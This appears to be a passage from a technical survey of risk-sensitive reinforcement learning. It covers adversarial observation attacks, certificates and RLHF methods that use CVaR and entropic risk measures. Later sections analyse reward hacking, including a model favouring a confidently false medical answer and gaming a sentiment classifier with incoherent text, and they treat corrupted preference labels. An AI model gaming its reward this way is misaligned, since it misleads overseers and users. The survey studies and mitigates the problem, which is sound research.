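Li and colleagues extend their analysis from one shifted observation to a whole run by assuming that the attacker changes only the first observation. They argue that this still captures long-term effects, because an early mistake influences everything that follows. The assumption is unrealistic as a description of attackers, because a later change may do more harm. A lander, for example, can recover from a false reading high above the ground, but perhaps not from one just before touchdown.

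The floor itself is more general than the assumption suggests. Suppose the attacker fixes a list of shifts δ₁, δ₂, … for the whole run in advance. The attack then has the same effect as moving the centre of the agent's own noise, taken over all steps together. The distance between the original and the shifted noise depends only on the total size of the list,

√(δ₁² + δ₂² + …),

and the resulting runs can't differ by more than the noise does. The same floor therefore holds however the attacker divides this total between steps. If the attacker chooses each shift in response to what has happened so far, the argument needs a stronger result, and Li and colleagues cite a 2021 theorem by Kumar and colleagues for this purpose.

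The bigger limitation is that the budget covers the whole run, whereas most studies in this field, including Liang and colleagues', let the attacker change every observation by up to a fixed amount. Over 400 steps, shifts of 0.01 each have a combined Euclidean norm of 0.2. With σ = 0.05, a single shift of 0.01 gives a distance of 0.08, but 400 of them give 0.95, which leaves almost no guarantee. More smoothing noise would help, but it also makes the policy perform worse without an attack. Before relying on such a certificate, an evaluator should check whether its attack size applies to each observation or to the whole run.

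### Choosing the risk level by testing

Li and colleagues treat the training β as a setting to tune, separate from the β that expresses how much the user dislikes risk. Their third experiment helps to explain why a moderate training β works best. A machine wears out from level 0 to level 9, and wear speeds up as it ages. Maintenance costs 2 and makes the machine like new, but once it reaches level 9, the repair costs 5. The best policy is to maintain the machine once wear reaches a certain threshold, and risk-averse training lowers that threshold.

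According to Li and colleagues, an agent with a lower threshold is more likely to make the same decision when the reading is wrong. This is true for a badly worn machine, but a lower threshold also creates new borderline cases at lower levels of wear. The main benefit is probably that mistakes at those levels do less harm. With the wear rates in the experiment, skipping maintenance at level 8 gives a 78 per cent chance of reaching level 9 by the next step. At level 7 the chance is 26 per cent, and at level 5 it is 0.3 per cent. (These figures assume that wear can reach level 9. The paper's printed formula stops at level 8, so a neglected machine would never fail.) An attacker who hides the wear from a cautious agent for one step therefore gains very little. If the threshold is too low, however, the agent keeps doing maintenance that prevents almost nothing, with or without an attack.

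Deriving a risk level from an estimated model error gives a sensible starting point, but it can't locate the point where more caution starts to make the policy worse. To find that point, the designer can train policies at several risk levels, from risk-neutral to clearly too cautious, and put each through the full set of tests. The designer can then compare the levels on average return without an attack and tail return under the strongest attack. If both get worse from one level to the next more cautious one, the second level is too cautious.

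The final figures must come from new runs and newly trained attackers, since picking the best of several noisy results exaggerates how good it is. With 100 runs per policy, the standard error on the fast route was 6.5. If ten equally good settings each had a standard error of that size, the best-looking one would appear about 10 points better than it was. An attacker used for tuning is also no longer an independent test, because the designer has selected a policy that happens to withstand it.

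### Changes that adversarial training doesn't cover

There is evidence that worst-case training can make a policy more fragile to changes the designer didn't specify. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, altered the images in Atari games in ways that require no knowledge of the policy, such as blurring them, rotating them by a few degrees, shifting them by a pixel or two, or changing their brightness. These changes did as much damage as an optimised attack, and sometimes more. In JamesBond, the agent scored 285 under the optimised attack and 45 after a change of brightness and contrast. In Pong, blurring produced the lowest possible score, −21.

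Korkmaz also reports that adversarially trained agents were more vulnerable than ordinary ones to several of these changes. The workshop paper *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning is Neither Robust Nor Safe* adds that these agents generalise less well, and *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that certified adversarial training limits generalisation.

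This doesn't contradict Liang and colleagues' results. Shifting an image by one pixel looks trivial to a person, but at the edge of an object it can change a pixel's value by far more than 3/255. Adversarial training can help within its limit and still do harm outside it. "Neither robust nor safe" is too sweeping, since these agents do resist the attacks they trained for. But the criticism is a good reason to include an ordinary risk-neutral agent in every comparison and to test both agents on changes neither was designed for.

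The studies of training methods and certificates differ most in how hard they tried to break the finished policy:

| Study | Use of the finished policy by the attacker | Average return without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Learned adversary, but no mention of retraining it for each driver | Shown only in graphs; fewest crashes of the six drivers |
| Ying and colleagues | Gradient attack on the current step only | Higher than PPO on five robots, clearly so on one |
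| Godbout and colleagues | Adversary learned alongside the policy | Not reported |
| Li and colleagues | No attacker, only a calculated floor | Not reported separately |
| Liang and colleagues | Attackers trained against the finished policy | Up to 8% lower than ordinary training on four Atari games |

Only Liang and colleagues clearly trained attackers against finished policies, and their method doesn't optimise a risk measure. None of these studies shows how a policy trained for CVaR or the entropic measure holds up against an attacker that has learned to exploit it. A developer who claims that such a policy resists attack will need to test it against an attacker of this kind.

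## Applying risk measures to training from human feedback

The methods so far all start from a reward that somebody has written down. Nobody can write a formula that scores every answer a language model might give, so developers usually learn the reward from people's choices between answers. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The learned reward may be wrong, which is a problem the delivery robot didn't have.

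### From comparisons to a reward

People see two answers, y and y′, to the same prompt x and pick the better one. The standard Bradley–Terry model assumes that they prefer y with probability

1 / (1 + exp(r(x, y′) − r(x, y))).

A network called the reward model learns the scores r under which the recorded choices are most likely. The developer then fine-tunes the language model on the return

G = r(x, y) − λ log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ),

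where π₀ is the model before this training. On average, the last term is λ times the relative entropy between the new model and the old one, so it penalises drifting too far.

Most of this work addresses the risk that a model with a good average return can still give a harmful answer in rare cases. The reward model's scores are also uncertain, because it learned from limited data and some of the comparisons in that data may be mistaken or malicious.

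A learned reward measures how reliably people reject an answer, not how much harm the answer would do. If people reject an answer 99 times in 100, the formula puts it 4.6 points below the alternative. If they reject it 999 times in 1,000, the gap is 6.9 points. Lethal instructions may therefore score only slightly below a rude reply. CVaR can account for the severity of a bad outcome only if the scores reflect it.

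### Fine-tuning on the worst answers

*Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) applies CVaR to RLHF. In each round, its algorithm, RA-RLHF, has the model answer B prompts and updates it only on the B₀ answers with the lowest returns. B₀ starts at B and falls gradually to αB, a schedule adapted from Greenberg and colleagues so that the model sees successes early on. For the same reason, training starts from a model already fine-tuned on positive text.

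The update differs slightly from the CVaR gradient because it uses PPO, which compares each answer's reward with a critic's estimate instead of the reward at the edge of the tail. It can therefore reinforce an answer in the tail that scored above the critic's estimate. In effect, the method is close to ordinary RLHF on the hardest prompts.

The main tests used GPT-2, a small model from 2019. It had to complete film reviews positively (IMDB) and continue online comments and other web text without toxicity (Jigsaw and RealToxicityPrompts). Existing classifiers supplied the scores, so the tests used no new human comparisons. The table gives average scores on the hardest prompts, with higher scores being better. Quark is an earlier method for unlearning unwanted behaviour.

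| Task | GPT-2 | Quark | Ordinary RLHF | RA-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | −2.61 | −2.01 | −1.16 | −0.44 |
| Jigsaw | 0.35 | 1.52 | 1.69 | 2.06 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 1.66 | 2.59 | 2.56 | 2.83 |

RA-RLHF had the best average on hard prompts in all three tasks, though its lead on IMDB was only 0.72, against standard deviations of 0.37 and 0.51 over three seeds. These averages don't show how bad the rarest answers still were.

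In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) train one model that takes the risk level α as an input, so a user can change α without retraining. They train it jointly with a small extra network that predicts the cut-off z in the CVaR formula for each prompt and risk level.

Their objective takes the CVaR of the rewards for each prompt's answers, then averages over prompts. Suppose nine prompts in ten are harmless and their answers always get a reward of 10, while the tenth is provocative and its answers get 10 or −20 with equal probability. Pooled across prompts, the rewards have the same distribution as the returns from the robot's fast route, so their CVaR at α = 0.1 is −5. Averaging the separate CVaRs gives 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7. A developer who worries about rare prompts should therefore pool the rewards before applying CVaR.

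Liu and colleagues trained on five risk levels and tested on four levels in between, mostly with a 70-million-parameter model. On Safe-RLHF, a test of harmful answers, the adjustable model's CVaR at 0.2 was 8.54, almost the same as the 8.58 scored by an RA-RLHF model trained only for that level. But their results leave it unclear whether users need the adjustment. The next table compares the adjustable model with an RA-RLHF model trained only for α = 0.1.

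| Test | CVaR at 0.2, adjustable | CVaR at 0.2, fixed | CVaR at 0.8, adjustable | CVaR at 0.8, fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe-RLHF | 8.54 | 8.48 | 9.19 | 9.14 |
| IMDB | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | −0.105 | −0.105 | −0.083 | −0.086 |

The fixed, cautious model does about as well as the adjustable one everywhere except on film reviews at α = 0.8, where the gap is smaller than the standard deviation between seeds. An adjustable risk level would be easier to justify on tasks where caution makes answers less useful, but these scores hardly measure that effect.

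### Playing against another model

Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, do without a single score for each answer. Their method uses a model of the probability that people prefer one answer to another, and treats training as a game in which two players each try to give the preferred answer. The value of an answer y is

ρ[ P(y preferred to y″) ],

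where y″ is a random answer from the opponent. Suppose one answer has a 60 per cent chance of winning against anything the opponent says. Another has a 75 per cent chance against four-fifths of the opponent's answers and no chance against the rest. Both win 60 per cent of the time on average, but at α = 0.2 their CVaRs are 0.6 and 0.

With risk aversion, the two players' values in this game no longer add up to a constant, which could have greatly increased the computation needed to solve it. Horwitz and colleagues prove that the game still has a single equilibrium, in which both players use the same policy, so training one model against itself is enough. Their proof of fast convergence requires a drift penalty strong enough for the chosen risk measure.

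The tail in this game is the set of opponent's answers that beat y, which may have nothing to do with harm. The framework also allows a risk measure over prompts, annotators or kinds of harm. A measure over annotators seems better suited to an answer that most people like and a few find dangerous.

In the experiments, a model won on a prompt only if a language-model judge preferred its answer and a separate model rated that answer safer. On the worst eighth of 100 random prompts, the best risk-averse model, which used the entropic measure, won 37.1 per cent of the time, against 27.1 per cent for its risk-neutral counterpart (standard deviations 9.5 and 12.3 points). It also did better on the three other sets of prompts, by 2.8 to 6.5 points. None of the other four risk-averse models beat the risk-neutral one on all four sets. The paper's claim of robustness without a loss in average performance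 is promising, but the evidence for better results on the worst prompts comes largely from one setting.

### Learning the reward and the policy together

The language-model methods above mostly take the reward or preference model as given. *RA-PbRL* (Zhao, Aguilar Escamill and colleagues, 2024) studies an agent that learns the reward, the transition probabilities and a risk-averse policy at the same time. Its feedback is which of two complete runs someone prefers, without any numerical rewards.

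Comparisons of complete runs don't determine how much each step contributed. Static risk can be calculated without this information, since it depends only on the total reward. Zhao and colleagues show that nested risk can be too. The agent can assign the whole reward to the end of the run and apply the measure backwards from there, because a reward already earned is a constant that adds to the value. The policy must then depend on the whole history of the run. Their objective is a weighted average of quantiles, of which CVaR is one example.

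The algorithm keeps a set of reward functions and a set of transition models that are consistent with the data so far. It discards every policy that can't be the best under any combination of the two. It then picks the two remaining policies whose values could differ most, runs both, obtains a comparison and uses it to narrow the sets.

Zhao and colleagues measure performance by regret, which is how far the chosen policies fall short of the best one in total. After K rounds, the regret under static CVaR is at most proportional to √K/α, ignoring logarithmic factors, so the average shortfall per round goes to zero. The bound for nested risk also grows when some reachable states are rarely visited, and a matching example shows that this is sometimes unavoidable.

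In a task with four states, three actions and six steps, the algorithm had lower regret than a risk-neutral method and an earlier nested-CVaR method, over 50 trials at each of four risk levels. The researchers also tested it on the simulated HalfCheetah robot, using 10,000 comparisons generated from the simulator's own rewards. The theory assumes that the reward is a linear function of known features, which is a strong assumption for human preferences.

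### When someone flips the comparisons

In *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026), a person compares each run with a fixed reference run. An attacker sees the honest choice and may reverse it, up to C times in K runs, but can't change the runs or what the agent observes about the environment. The objective is static CVaR, and the agent plans with its remaining target as part of the state.

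A false comparison does the most damage when it involves features that few other comparisons cover. The algorithm therefore gives less weight to comparisons involving those features, which caps the influence of any single flipped label. It sets each weight before it receives the label, so the attacker can't change the weight by flipping that label. The algorithm also widens its range of plausible rewards to allow for C flipped labels.

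With known transition probabilities, the regret is at most of the order of

(d/m) · √(K/α) + dC/(mα),

ignoring logarithms and smaller terms. Here d is the number of reward features and m is a lower limit on how strongly a change in reward affects people's choices. Without corruption, moving from α = 0.2 to α = 0.1 multiplies the bound by about 1.4, but it doubles the corruption term. An error in the reward of a run in the tail can count up to 1/α times as much as it would in a plain average. Caution about outcomes thus makes the agent more sensitive to false feedback.

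The damage per run shrinks towards zero as K grows if the attacker can flip only a fixed number of comparisons. But if the attacker can flip 1 per cent of all comparisons, the corruption term stays at about d/(100mα) per run, no matter how long training lasts.

Ni and Lai tested the method on a two-step task with nine possible controllers, 6,000 runs and α = 0.2. With 20 flips, its average regret was between 2,603 and 2,700 under four kinds of attack, about half that of the same method without the weights. An agent that ignored corruption sometimes had lower regret than both versions, because it considered a narrower range of rewards and so explored less. But with 80 flips, its range failed to contain the true reward throughout training in every trial. In these tests, the robust method gave up some performance in exchange for its guarantee. The method also needs an upper limit on C in advance,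 which a developer may not have.

### Seeking risk to find new solutions

Jiang and colleagues used the entropic measure with a positive β to favour rare successes in reasoning models, as described in the section on choosing a measure. They also explain why ordinary training can miss them. Suppose a model gives the best answer (reward 1) 1 per cent of the time, a mediocre one (reward 0.6) 50 per cent of the time and a useless one (reward 0) otherwise. One ordinary gradient step of size 1 makes the best answer about 0.2 per cent less likely, because the mediocre answer is also better than average and gains far more. With β = 4, a step of the same size makes the best answer 2.2 per cent more likely.

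The benefit appears in several models. With one attempt per problem, the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B averaged 27.7 per cent over six mathematics benchmarks after ordinary training and 30.3 per cent after risk-seeking training. With 32 attempts, it averaged 48.1 and 53.1 per cent respectively. In an analysis of a 7-billion-parameter model, 8 per cent of problems went from never solved to sometimes solved, and 3 per cent went the other way.

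But risk-seeking training doesn't always add new abilities. On the MATH500 benchmark, a Llama model solved 89.6 per cent of problems within 32 attempts before either kind of training. Ordinary training cut this to 78.4 per cent, and risk-seeking training cut it to 83.8 per cent. Jiang and colleagues suspect that the best policy was too far from the starting point for training to find.

The reward in these experiments comes from checking a final answer. The same objective would be more dangerous with a learned reward, because overestimates tend to be concentrated among the highest scores, and a positive β gives those scores the most weight.

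### Errors that never reach the tail

A risk-averse objective doesn't solve this problem, because it guards against low scores and here the reward model scores a bad answer too highly. Suppose correct answers to a medical question score 6 or 12 with equal probability, since people find some of them hard to follow. A confident false answer always scores 8, although its true value is −20. Ordinary training favours the correct answers, which average 9. At α = 0.5, the correct answers have a CVaR of 6, while the false answer's is 8 because its score never varies, so risk-averse training favours the false answer. It does so at every α below 0.75.

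In a milder example from Chaudhary and colleagues, the prompt is a review that calls a film awful and its plot stupid, then breaks off at the acting. The risk-averse model continues that the acting was fantastic and that the reviewer would happily watch the film again. The classifier scores this continuation +0.69, against −1.50 for the one from ordinary RLHF, because it measures sentiment and not whether the review makes sense. Their coherence test couldn't detect the problem because it measured how well each model predicted a fixed set of positive texts, not the quality of what it wrote.

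Researchers call this kind of exploitation reward hacking. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) cites experiments in which stronger optimisation of a learned reward lowered the true one, and work showing that RLHF can make wrong answers more convincing. It also notes that the drift penalty can fail when large errors are too common. For example, suppose one answer in a million scores 1,000 points too high. Raising its frequency to one in a hundred adds about 10 points to the average score, but the relative entropy is only 0.08, so even with λ = 10 the penalty is less than one point.

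CVaR helps a little here. If all other answers score the same, an overrated answer does not raise CVaR at α = 0.1 until it makes up more than 90 per cent of answers, so training is less likely to drift towards it from occasional use. But a model that gives the overrated answer every time still gets the highest CVaR.

A check that doesn't rely on the reward model is more useful. Liu and colleagues had a separate language model rate the safety of the answers, and its ratings broadly matched their ranking of the methods. They acknowledge that human evaluation would be better, since a policy can exploit a learned reward without giving better answers.

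### Using several reward models

If the developer trains several reward models, their disagreement gives some warning of an error. A risk measure can then apply to the different scores for one answer, much as Eriksson and Dimitrakakis applied one across plausible models of the environment. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the adjusted score

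r̃ = −λ log E[exp(−r/λ)],

where the average runs over the possible rewards for that answer. This is the entropic measure with β = −1/λ, so the strength of the drift penalty also sets the degree of pessimism. The limits and expansion of that measure correspond to three rules that developers had already used separately: the average score, the lowest score, and the average minus a variance penalty.

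Suppose five reward models all score a correct answer at 7. Four of them score a false answer at 10, and the fifth scores it at 0. The false answer has the higher average, 8, but its adjusted score at λ = 5 is 5.9, so training prefers the correct answer. If the fifth model makes the same mistake as the others, the false answer scores 10 under every rule.

The reward models in an ensemble are likely to share mistakes, because developers often build them all from the same base model. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that an ensemble with a shared bias leads to the policy that suits the biased average reward, so adding more models of the same kind doesn't remove the error. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) warns that all the models may err in the same way on unfamiliar answers, which optimisation tends to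 produce.

Ensembles are still worthwhile. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites experiments in which combining scores cautiously substantially reduced the problem, especially when the comparisons were noisy. But it also cites a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving in which disagreement between reward models was a poor guide to where they needed correcting. Asking people about the answers the models disagreed on most worked no better than asking about random ones.

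Another option is to be pessimistic about anything unfamiliar, even when the reward models agree. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains policies against a worst-case reward and compares them with an ensemble. Its worst-case calculation gives the lowest feasible reward to every state and action that the data don't cover. This can catch an error that all the reward models share, but it also penalises good answers that are new.

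*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* points out that a developer needs information from outside the ensemble to estimate an error that the ensemble's members share. The most direct source is new human judgements of the trained model's own answers, including the highest-scoring ones.
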